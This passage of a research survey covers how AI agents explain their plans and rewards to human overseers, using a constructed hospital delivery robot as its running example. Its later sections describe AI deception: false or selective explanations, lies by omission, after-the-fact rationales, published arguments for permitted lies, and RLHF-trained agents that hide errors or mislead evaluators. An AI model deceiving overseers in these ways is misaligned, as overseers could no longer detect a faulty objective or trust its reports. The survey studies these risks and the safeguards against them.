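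None of the models asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told them to ask, and a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 played the human and answered. The results were mixed. In BlocksWorld, Gemma's share of completely correct answers rose from 11% to 47% with one form of the prompt, but in the Rovers domain, Qwen's fell from 52% to 37% with another. After asking questions, the models were more likely to add goals that the human did not have. With one prompt, the share of Qwen's answers with such extra goals rose from 11% to 36%.

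The simulated human partly explains both the gains and the losses. It often listed the hidden goals, so the other model had nothing to work out. At other times it gave false information, such as that the robot's list of goals was already complete.

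## How people respond to these explanations

Many of the experiments so far had no human participants. REVEALE's tester appears to have been a program, and Sikes and Sreedharan used a language model in place of the human. Studies with human participants measure different outcomes. After hearing an explanation, a person may accept the agent's plan, become able to predict what it will do in a new situation, or notice that its objective is wrong. An explanation that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

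The constructed hospital robot example shows why. Overseers accept the trip whether they hear only that the lift is slow or hear instead that there is no penalty for disturbing patients. But those who hear about the lift wrongly predict that the robot will go back to the loop once the lift is repaired, while those who hear about the missing penalty correctly predict that it will stay in the ward. Neither accepting the trip nor predicting the route shows whether overseers realise that someone should restore the penalty, so a researcher would have to ask them that separately.

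### Explaining a route and judging one

The main test of model reconciliation on people is a study that Chakraborti and colleagues released as a preprint in 2018. In its scenario, a robot is inside a damaged building, and a commander outside has a map that no longer shows the rubble correctly.

In the first part, participants played the robot's role. They saw the true map, the robot's plan and a teammate's faulty map, and marked changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan worked and was the best available. Each person explained 12 plans. The 12 people who received only these instructions mostly reported every difference between the maps, which is a model patch. Another ten people were told to use as little information as they could, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group's complete lists were short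 enough for nobody to mind.

The instructions asked participants to mark a map, which encouraged them to report model differences. Even so, they were less confident that these differences were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. Others left out facts that the teammate would learn by watching the robot, such as that a corridor it has just driven down isn't blocked. Leaving out such facts saves effort when the teammate's false belief is about rubble, but it would work badly when the false belief is about the robot's objective, which a single trip does not reveal.

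In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also pass. To discourage guessing, the researchers announced a penalty of 400 points for approving a route that would fail, although every route in the study worked.

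People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. The most telling cases were plan patches, which cover only the actions in the plan. On four or five of the maps (the preprint gives both figures), a plan patch showed that the route worked but not whether a better one existed. The researchers counted "workable" as the right answer in these cases, and participants usually gave it. They must have been checking the explanation against the map, because someone who approved every explained route would have called these routes the best.

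This is good evidence that people can accept a plan for the right reasons, but the setting was favourable because a route on a map is easy to check and the two sides shared a goal and disagreed only about rubble. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. That was reasonable, since the robot never proposed a route that failed, but it is little evidence of how they would have treated a robot that deserved less trust.

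Some people never heard the explanation because they did not ask for it. As noted earlier, participants in this study did not ask a question about 40% of the time when, according to the theory, they should have. They seemed to fall into two groups, one markedly more cautious than the other, according to the preprint. An agent that waits for questions would therefore leave some overseers unaware of a difference in the objective, which is a reason for it to volunteer such differences.

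The study also gives a rough estimate of how much worse the robot's routes become when it avoids explanations. Its best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 edits to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no edits, and the commander asked far fewer questions about them, but their plan cost was 16. Later work by Zakershahrak and colleagues suggests that the robot can help the listener with less sacrifice in route quality by putting the edits in a good order, which improved people's performance on a task and reduced their mental effort.

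### Understanding a reward

A reward function is harder to draw on a map, but *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2021 research plan, argues that the effort is worthwhile because people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding of their wishes will be able to teach it more efficiently.

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah then compared a broad range of techniques in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Rewards with more features were harder for people to understand and took more effort. Telling people the reward directly worked well however complex it was, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. Of the other techniques, abstraction worked best. It groups related features, for example by replacing separate penalties for patients, visitors and staff with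 one for people. When the reward was complex, abstractions also reduced the workload, and participants rated them more highly.

A person can understand an agent's reward in two ways. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's, and found that they reflect two underlying components. Feature alignment is agreement about what matters and how much. Policy alignment is agreement about what an agent with that reward would do, which is close to being able to predict the agent's behaviour.

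An explanation can improve one more than the other. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) generated abstractions automatically by looking for descriptions that maximise

information about the reward − β × information about the features.

Both quantities are in bits. The number β sets how strongly the method favours a simple description. As β rises, the method merges features with similar rewards. The researchers also measured distortion, the error in predicting the reward from the description. In both test settings, simpler descriptions were associated with a lower workload, and less distorted ones with better knowledge of the features. But lower distortion was associated with better knowledge of the agent's behaviour in only one setting, a grid that the agent had to cross.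 The pictures were more complicated in the other setting, which involved collecting coloured samples, and Sanneman and colleagues conclude that designers need to display abstractions carefully.

An accurate abstraction could still hide the hospital robot's fault. Without a penalty for crossing the ward, a metre of ward and a metre of corridor have the same reward, so the method would tend to merge them. The explanation "There is no penalty for the kind of place the robot crosses" would be short and free of distortion, but an overseer might read it without thinking of the patients. These measures compare the person's beliefs with the agent's actual reward, so someone who perfectly understands a bad reward gets a perfect score.

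Partial information about a reward may not help people understand an agent much. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) divided 124 non-experts into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is attending to. Another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expects, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

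### Warnings with and without reasons

People also act on explanations, and a robot can use this to correct them. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person who plays badly is reasoning well but has missed part of the reward. Their robot works out which part:

1. It trains a policy for each combination of parts that the person might know about.
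2. It watches the person and finds the combination that best predicts their moves.
3. It simulates where this will lead, and how much better the person would do if they knew one more part.
4. If an interruption seems worthwhile, it tells them the part that would help most.

A reward with n parts has 2^n combinations, so the method soon becomes impractical as rewards grow.

The experiment used a version of Sudoku with coloured blocks. A person and a robot arm each filled half of a six-by-six board. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch. The robot had access to every solution. When the person picked up a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot warned them before they put it down.

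The robot interrupted 20 of the 26 university participants over a move that would cause the task to fail. The other six made no such mistake. The robot told ten participants only that the move would cause failure, and told the other ten which rule it would eventually break as well. Eight of the ten games with only a warning ended in failure, compared with two of the ten in which the robot also gave the reason. Tabrez and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, but by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time.

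In the survey afterwards, people who had ignored a warning without a reason said they did not trust it because the move looked valid and the robot did not say what was wrong with the move. Of the two people who ignored a warning with a reason, one had been too absorbed in the game to take it in, and the other had begun to think of the robot as a competitor.

Giving reasons seems to make people much more willing to follow advice. One participant who thought their own move had been right still wrote, "I was able to trust him easily when he gave the reasons". This deference helped in this game because the robot's advice was always right, but it would have been a problem if the robot had been mistaken.

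The method assumes that the robot has the true reward, so any disagreement counts as the person's error. Tabrez and colleagues also leave out people who believe in a reward that doesn't exist. The hospital overseer is one of these people, because they believe in a charge that is missing from the robot's objective. A version of the method that covered this case would still treat the overseer's belief in the charge as a misconception to correct.

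### Conversation and templates

A language model can make explanations more pleasant to use without improving people's decisions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 possible goals was worth points, but there wasn't enough time for all of them. A planner could show participants which goals conflicted and what they would have to give up. It had no access to the points, so people had to decide for themselves which goals to keep.

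One group chose from fixed questions and read answers built from templates. The other group could ask questions in their own words or pick from suggestions, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated between the group and the planner.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score, out of a possible 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
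| Questions asked, on average | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants rated the conversational explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. A designer who relied on these ratings would overestimate the benefit.

Conversation saved people some effort, since one question in ordinary language could replace several of the fixed ones. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, while the template group showed no such pattern. Asking more questions in conversation may have helped people plan better, or keener participants may simply have both asked more and planned better. All the participants planned the same afternoon, so the results might differ on other tasks.

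The translation was also imperfect. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its summaries of the planner's answers were accurate. An overseer looking for a missing charge would need to know whether they were, because a summary could easily drop one item from a list.

### Accepting a wrong decision

In the studies of routes and warnings, people did best when they believed what the robot told them. Research on AI advice suggests that explanations may also persuade people when the system is wrong. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people recommendations from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

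Model reconciliation has a similar problem, because an overseer can fully understand a true and complete explanation and still approve a bad plan, as with the robot that broke the light bulbs.

Defenders of explanation can reply that its form matters, and that people judge better when they see a contrast. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this general support. It compared several kinds of explanation among 286 people working with an artificial agent and found benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, but confidence scores did poorly.

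The most direct evidence for the reply comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), which tested whether people can tell that an agent has got worse. The agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants knew how the game was scored: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any actions they disagreed with. The system then proposed a replacement policy that fitted their corrections, choosing from a small set that the researchers had trained in advance. Each policy in the set came from a different reward, so some cared too little about lava or wanted the wrong balls. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. Most groups then saw the old and new policies side by side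 and chose between them:

- One group saw both policies on the board where they had given their corrections.
- Another saw them on a random board.
- A third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.
- A control group saw only a notice that the agent had changed, and had to accept the update.

People tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Those who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at judging whether it had helped, especially when the new policy was worse. They also judged more accurately how far to trust the agent.

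This is encouraging, because the worse policies did come from worse objectives. But participants were given the correct scoring rule and only had to choose the better of two policies, not to identify what was wrong with the other one's objective. Solomon and colleagues also used the correct rule to find the most revealing board, which nobody could do if the rule were in doubt.

A planning agent might avoid this last difficulty by comparing its own objective with the one it thinks the overseer has in mind. The hospital robot could plan the delivery once without the charge and once with it, using the true route costs both times. It would choose the ward without the charge and the loop with it. Showing the overseer both routes would direct their attention to the charge, provided the robot had estimated their beliefs correctly. None of these studies tested such a display.

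### Noticing a wrong objective

Simply watching an agent with a faulty reward may not be enough. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm that learns to carry a cup from demonstrations. The robot had learned too little about one consideration, such as keeping away from a laptop, and asked for three more demonstrations. Everyone tried three versions of the request. In one the robot just asked, in another it first performed the task using its faulty reward, and in the third it named the consideration it was unsure about.

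The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Naming the consideration raised the score by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked, and by 0.016 when it performed the task first. The last two results were statistically indistinguishable, so people who had watched the fault taught the robot no better than people who had not. This happened even though the researchers had told everyone what the robot should care about and reminded them before each version.

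The gain is small, and part of it comes from the learning method. When the robot had named a consideration, the program gave the new demonstrations extra weight as evidence about that consideration. The researchers also arranged for the robot to always name the right one, so the people in this study responded well to a diagnosis that the researchers, not the robot, had made.

The table sets out what each study asked of its participants, and whether they faced an agent with a faulty objective.

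| Study | What it measured | Faulty objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Whether people judged a route correctly | No |
| Sanneman and Shah | Understanding of a reward, and workload | No |
| Tabrez and colleagues | Whether people followed a warning, and their opinion of the robot | No |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | The quality of people's own choices | No |
| Solomon and colleagues | Whether people could tell a better policy from a worse one | Yes, but they knew the right one |
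| Merker and colleagues | Whether people taught the robot better | Yes, but the robot named the gap |

None of these studies measured whether people who hear an explanation of a plan notice, unprompted, that the agent has the wrong objective. The study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* came close with a different approach, asking people to pick out better reward functions.

The missing test could use the hospital example. Participants would first learn what the hospital wants, including quiet wards. They would then see the robot take the ward route and hear either that the lift is slow or that the robot's objective has no penalty for going through the wards. The researcher would ask them whether the trip was sensible, where the robot will go once the lift works again, and whether they would change its instructions. Some participants should get a robot with the right objective, because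 otherwise a person who always wants to change the instructions would appear to catch every fault.

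## Explanations that deceive or manipulate

In the test just proposed, both explanations of the trip through the ward are true. Model reconciliation could produce a false one just as easily, because it searches only for edits that make the agent's plan optimal in the overseer's model. A separate rule keeps the edits true by requiring each one to agree with the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their 2017 paper that, without this rule, the planner could give explanations "that it knows are not true, and thus deceive the human".

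### A lie that explains the plan

Suppose that, in the constructed hospital example, the detour is gone and the lift works again. The ward route now costs 4 and the loop 10, as the overseer believes. The two models differ only in the penalty of 8 for disturbing patients, which the overseer thinks applies but the robot's objective lacks. The robot goes through the ward, and the overseer asks why.

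| What the robot tells the overseer | True? | Ward route against loop, as the overseer then sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 12 against 10 |
| "There is no charge" | Yes | 4 against 10 |
| "The lift is slow, so the loop costs 14" | No | 12 against 14 |
| "The ward route costs only 1" | No | 9 against 10 |

Each of the three statements is a single edit that makes the trip look optimal. Only one is true, and the robot could invent many more false ones, since any cost of 12 or more for the loop would work. Without the honesty rule, a search for the shortest explanation does not favour the true statement. The overseer has a strong reason to prefer it, because it reveals the missing charge, while the false ones give them no reason to examine the objective.

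A search for monotonic explanations would reject both lies, provided it counts the correction of a lie as something the overseer may learn later. An overseer who learns that the lift works will again compare 12 with 10. Any explanation that depends on a falsehood fails in the same way, because correcting the falsehood removes what made the plan look right. But the test requires the agent's own model, so an overseer who knows that model only from what the agent reports can't run it.

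A lie can also be shorter than the truth. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a robot that takes a roundabout route through a damaged building to photograph a swimming pool. The honest explanation needs two edits, one for each of two piles of rubble. The robot could instead justify its route with one false edit, claiming that no door connects the engine room to the pool, that rubble blocks the door, or that there is a monster behind it.

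Chakraborti and Kambhampati observe that lying greatly enlarges the search, and conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier. If two models contain 40 different statements between them and disagree about 10, there are 1,024 combinations of true edits. If the agent may add or remove any of the 40, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. The larger search is only partly reassuring, because a search that tries short explanations first may stop long before it has checked them all. The true explanations are still among the candidates, so allowing lies never makes the shortest explanation longer.

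They also point out that if the edits can be false, an explanation can defend a bad plan. The search can ignore the agent's model and look for any change to the overseer's beliefs that makes a given plan seem optimal. An overseer who hears such an explanation can no longer detect bad planning, let alone a wrong objective.

*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. The 2017 honesty rule makes an agent honest in this sense but does not make it truthful. The wheelchair-mounted arm that reported a closed drawer as open was honest, because its records listed the drawer as open.

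### Misleading someone without a false statement

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) uses a theory by the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who hold that deception works by "showing the false" or "hiding the true". An agent can do either without saying anything untrue. The table lists four ways the delivery robot could leave its overseer with a false belief.

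| Method | Example | Is what the robot says true? |
|---|---|---|
| False edit | It blames a slow lift after the lift has been repaired | No |
| Selective true edit | The lift really is slow, and it mentions this but not the missing charge | Yes |
| After-the-fact rationale | It says that the ward has a smoother floor, which played no part in its planning | Yes |
| Action chosen to shape beliefs | It takes the loop only when the overseer is in the corridor | It says nothing |

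Some after-the-fact rationales are harmless. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula and then explains the answer with a drawing. The drawing helps the user see why the answer is right, although it does not show how the robot reached it. In another example, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty. Even if the old cup was dirty, the robot replaced it because it was broken.

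Both rationales differ from the process behind the behaviour, so what matters is what the listener wants to know. A user who wants to check an answer can do so with the drawing. An overseer who wants to know what an agent is pursuing needs the reason it acted on. They can test a suspect reason by changing the circumstances. If the robot still goes through the ward after the floor has become rough, the smooth floor was not the reason. (The same doubt arises about the reasoning that language models write down.)

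Actions are harder to check because they may not seem to need explaining. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that explicable behaviour only has to match what the person expects, and the reasons behind it need not be the ones the person assumes. In a playful variant of their example, the human asks for a photograph of the pool, and the robot takes the expected route because it wants to enjoy the pool after a day of searching through rubble. The human sees nothing odd.

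### Is a minimal explanation a lie by omission?

In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that one could call a minimal explanation a lie by omission, since the agent may rely on the person's remaining false beliefs to keep it short. They set the problem aside by using "lie" only for information that the agent knows to be false. But the problem remains in the pool example. The robot mentions the two piles of rubble, which is true and satisfies the human, but leaves the human's map wrong. Later that day, the human learns that a wall has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in through the gap, and the robot has to add that this way is blocked too.

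Omission can be defended because every useful explanation leaves something out. Chakraborti and colleagues compare the agent to a doctor, who explains less to a patient than to another doctor. An agent that reported every difference between its model and the human's would make the important ones harder to find.

The comparison works when the missing facts would not change what the listener does. Someone who only wonders why Fetch tucked its arm loses little by not hearing about its torso. But if the hospital overseer hears only that the lift is slow, they will leave a faulty objective in place. The search treats the two cases alike because it checks whether the plan looks optimal, not what the listener will do next. It would therefore be odd to accuse the robot of lying, but the overseer is no better off than if it had lied.

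An agent that asks questions before it explains, as in a conditional explanation, could make this worse. It can learn from the answers where the person's knowledge has gaps, and use those gaps to say less. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this worrying at first sight but legitimate, because human explanations are selective too. They also observe that somebody would have to program the other deceptions on purpose, whereas omission comes with any search for the shortest explanation.

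### What people say about lying to a teammate

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about lies that help a team. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. In one condition, 49 people imagined that they had a human teammate. In another, 50 people judged a robot that was working with a human. In the last, 48 people imagined that they had a robot teammate. Everyone rated the same behaviour on a five-point scale:

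- **Shaping beliefs.** One teammate falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the other will search elsewhere. Opinion split into two camps, for and against, in all three conditions. It hardly changed when participants heard that the other teammate would probably find out.
- **A white lie.** A teammate asks about a convoluted route. The true explanation involves several piles of rubble, but "the door on the left is blocked" is shorter and would satisfy them. About 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of telling it this lie. If the teammate was likely to find out, approval disappeared except when that teammate was a robot.
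- **An after-the-fact rationale.** The explanation is that two parts of the building do not connect on the upper side of the map. This is accurate, but nobody used it in planning the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected and more than half approved. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation and 20 points higher when a robot received it.
- **Blocking a path.** One teammate blocks the other's way so that the other has to unlock a door that both can then use. People were ambivalent about doing this to a human, but about 60% approved of doing it to a robot.

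The survey is weak evidence that people would let a robot lie to them. The highest approval came from people who imagined deceiving a robot, and no participants were asked to imagine that a robot had deceived them. The wording also favoured approval, because participants had to say whether the untrue information was "fine" because it made the team more effective. They therefore knew that the lie would work, which a real overseer would not know.

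The broad acceptance of after-the-fact rationales is more relevant, and worrying. People seem content with an accurate statement that makes sense of a route, whether or not it was the agent's reason. That attitude is sensible when a corridor is blocked, but an overseer who shared it would accept "the ward has a smoother floor" and learn nothing about the objective.

### The argument for permitted lies

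In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that a lie could be justified when the agent and the person want the same thing, the agent knows more or can reason faster, and there is little time or bandwidth for a full explanation. A short falsehood would then lead the person to act as they would have if told the whole truth, or better, so the team gains and nobody seems to lose. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2019) adds the example of a digital assistant that tells its user white lies for the user's own benefit, to make them eat healthily.

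Chakraborti and Kambhampati take their main precedent from medicine. An ancient text in the Hippocratic tradition advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and placebos can relieve symptoms only while patients trust the doctor who prescribes them. But they also report that support for deceiving patients has fallen considerably, and they cite the philosopher Sissela Bok on "cumulative harm", the loss of trust that follows once people know that doctors deceive. The comparison is also limited because the relationship between doctor and patient aims to make the patient independent again, which is not generally true of the relationship between people and machines.

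*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* recommends that designers either avoid deception or obtain consent to it in advance. But people who don't know what the agent is concealing don't know what they are agreeing to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati mention Chester v Afshar, a 2004 British case in which a surgeon had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient won without having to prove that she would have refused the operation. By analogy, an agent should disclose a missing charge even if it made no difference to today's route.

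*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* takes another approach, in which the ethics of a lie in negotiation depend on whether there is an "invitation of trust", which varies between cultures. On this view, a bluff about one's best price may be acceptable. An agent that offers to explain itself to its overseer is inviting trust, so the same reasoning counts against lying there.

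Even a well-meant lie can go wrong if the agent is mistaken about the facts. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people may then judge the agent more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake. They do not think researchers yet know when a system could lie with confidence, and they call for better models of trust.

The most serious objection is that the argument for permitted lies assumes the agent and the overseer want the same thing, which is what an overseer investigating a surprise is trying to find out. Chakraborti and Kambhampati treat lying for the greater good as largely separate from the problem of misspecified values, because a designer could engineer such lies even if the team's goals were precisely defined. They are right that such lies don't require misspecified values, but an agent with a wrong objective would use that objective to decide which lies are beneficial. With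 no penalty for waking patients in its objective, the delivery robot would count a lie that keeps it on the ward route as a saving of 6 on every trip.

Permitting an agent to lie also makes its honest statements less informative. Suppose the overseer sees the robot in the ward and thinks it equally likely that the lift is slow or that the charge is missing. The robot blames the lift. If it never lies, the overseer knows the lift is slow. If a robot with no charge would blame the lift half the time, the chance that the charge is missing is still one in three. If it would always blame the lift, the chance is one in two, the same as before the overseer asked.

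### Deception that nobody designed

In the cases described so far, an explanation could be false only if someone removed the honesty rule. Training can have a similar effect unintentionally. A program that learns which messages stop people from finding its behaviour odd, without modelling their beliefs, may have no honesty rule to remove. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that such explanations may become whatever users find satisfying, whether or not they are true.

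Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a more general version of the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models with a reward model learned from people's choices. Earlier analyses assumed that these people can see everything the model does. Lang and colleagues assume that they see only part of it, such as a log file, and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. Training then rewards the apparent value of what the model did:

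apparent value = average true value of everything the evaluator thinks may have happened.

In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can let the log show any error, hide errors with a standard command, or skip the installation. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. The table shows how valuable each result looks to a fairly trusting evaluator, who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%, and to a suspicious one, who puts it at 90%. Hiding an error carries an extra penalty of 1.

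| What happened | True value | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error shown | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Did not try | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

Suppose the installation works half the time and the evaluator is trusting. An agent that shows its errors has a true and apparent average value of 3.5, while one that hides them has a true average of only 3 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that people overestimate the agent more than they would the best policy and that its apparent value is higher.

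Now suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the evaluator is suspicious. The best policy is not to try, which is worth 1. But an empty log looks like a hidden failure and has an apparent value of −4.4, while trying openly averages −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that isn't worth making, because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which the agent makes people underestimate it less at the expense of the task. An overseer can't avoid both problems just by becoming more suspicious.

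Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to fail in their setting. They compare a policy that only appears to be best with one that is best but doesn't appear to be. The first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first policy must therefore have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

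The proof does not require an agent that intends to deceive. It also does not cover explanations, because Lang and colleagues assume that the agent does not directly tell the evaluator what happened. An agent that chose its own account of events would have another way to raise its apparent value. If the delivery robot learned from its overseer's approval, the explanation "the lift is slow" would earn the same reward whether or not it was true, unless somebody checked.

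### Models that learn to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in people's judgements. They trained small language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to decide within a few minutes whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell when people were wrong.

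| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, so they were not putting in less effort. Some of the trained model's answers included invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3%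 of the full set.

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the other experiments, so those results may or may not hold up. But it would be wrong to cite the rise of 18 to 24 points as the effect of ordinary RLHF on people's judgement.

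Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers, regardless of what went wrong in the training. The study is still some evidence that a model trained against an easily fooled reward can also fool people, but it no longer shows that standard training produces such a model. Lang and colleagues' argument follows from the definitions, so it does not depend on the experiment.

Two studies from 2026, by Fein and colleagues and by He and colleagues, found biases in reward models which suggest that a model could still earn higher rewards by sounding more certain than it should. But both studies examined the rewards, not what people believed after reading the outputs, so they do not show how often models learn to mislead people this way.

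### Safeguards

An overseer can check each edit separately. RADAR, a planning assistant that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, lets the user veto parts of an explanation. In their firefighting example, the plan alerts the fire chief at several points, and RADAR explains that this is necessary before sending rescuers or large engines. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and the system replans. The veto is meant to correct the planner's mistakes, but it would also block a lie if the user knew it was false.

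Overseers often do not know whether an explanation is true, so they need a source of information other than the agent. Someone could check the lift by riding it. For a planning program, a separate checker could look up each edit in the model that the planner used, and would find a cost of 10 for the loop, not 14. This takes little computation, because it involves no search and each edit is a single statement. It would catch false edits but not omissions, and neither RADAR's designers nor the inventors of model reconciliation report testing it on an agent that lies.

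To avoid misleading by omission, the agent could disclose its whole objective with every explanation, not just the parts it thinks the overseer has wrong. The overseer would then see that the objective contains no charge, even if the lift fully accounted for today's trip and even if the robot had misjudged what they believed. The closest evidence is Sanneman and Shah's finding that people understood rewards well when told them directly, though this took more work. Their study did not involve deception, and a long list could hide a missing item as effectively as saying nothing would.

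Follow-up questions would make such a list easier to use. *Truthful AI* describes "truthfulness amplification", in which people ask a truthful system whether something it said earlier was misleading. The hospital overseer could ask, "Would you have gone through the ward if the lift had been working?" If the robot had told only part of the truth, it would have to say yes, and the overseer would know to look further. But a robot willing to lie could say no, so follow-up questions are a remedy for selective truths and have to be combined with checks on what the agent says.

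Attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity have worked poorly on this problem. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity. The probe had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. The doubts about their training apply here too, but a method that detects deliberately trained deception won't necessarily detect deception that nobody planned.

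A better safeguard is to avoid rewarding the agent for satisfying the overseer. It is the only one of these safeguards that researchers have tested directly as a way to prevent misleading behaviour. When Wen and colleagues trained models on answers that were correct rather than answers that appeared correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Lang and colleagues kept the human feedback but corrected for what the evaluator could not see. In a simulation of four small cases where ordinary training failed, the correction led to the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not contain enough information to identify the right reward. They also gave the program exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, which no real system has.

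An agent could be rewarded for explanations that are true and help the overseer predict what it does next. If a robot said it was staying in the ward because the lift was slow, but still stayed there after the lift was repaired, its explanation would score badly, however satisfying the overseer had found it. Training explanations to be correct requires something to check them against. For a planning program, this is the model it plans with, which anyone with access can read, but a trained network usually has no such file.

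## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Billions of numerical weights determine what it does, and none is labelled as the cost of a corridor or a penalty for waking patients. Model reconciliation needs those labels because every edit it reports comes from the agent's model. Using it on a language-model agent therefore requires first finding a substitute for the agent's model.

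Suppose a language-model agent now dispatches the delivery robot in the constructed hospital example. The agent reads the hospital's messages, picks a route for each delivery and writes down its reasons. It sends the robot through the ward, and the overseer wants to know whether the agent gives any weight to the patients. The overseer could fit a simple model to the agent's behaviour, read what it writes about itself, or ask researchers to examine the network.

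### Fitting a symbolic model afterwards

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) shows how to explain the decisions of agents whose model people can't read, such as a neural network or a simulator. The method requires only that a program can try actions in that model and record the results and costs. The user names an alternative plan and lists the concepts they use to think about the task, and the system uses those concepts in its explanation.

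Their main example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. A user asks why it didn't simply walk left. The system finds the answer as follows:

1. It learns to recognise each concept, such as "skull on the left", from examples of states with and without it.
2. It lists every concept that was absent when the user's alternative failed. Any of these could be the missing precondition.
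3. It takes random walks from states near the two plans, looking for other states in which the same action works.
4. Whenever the action works without one of the listed concepts, it crosses that concept off.
5. It reports a concept that is still on the list, in this case "no skull on the left". If the list is empty, it reports that the user's concepts cannot explain the failure.

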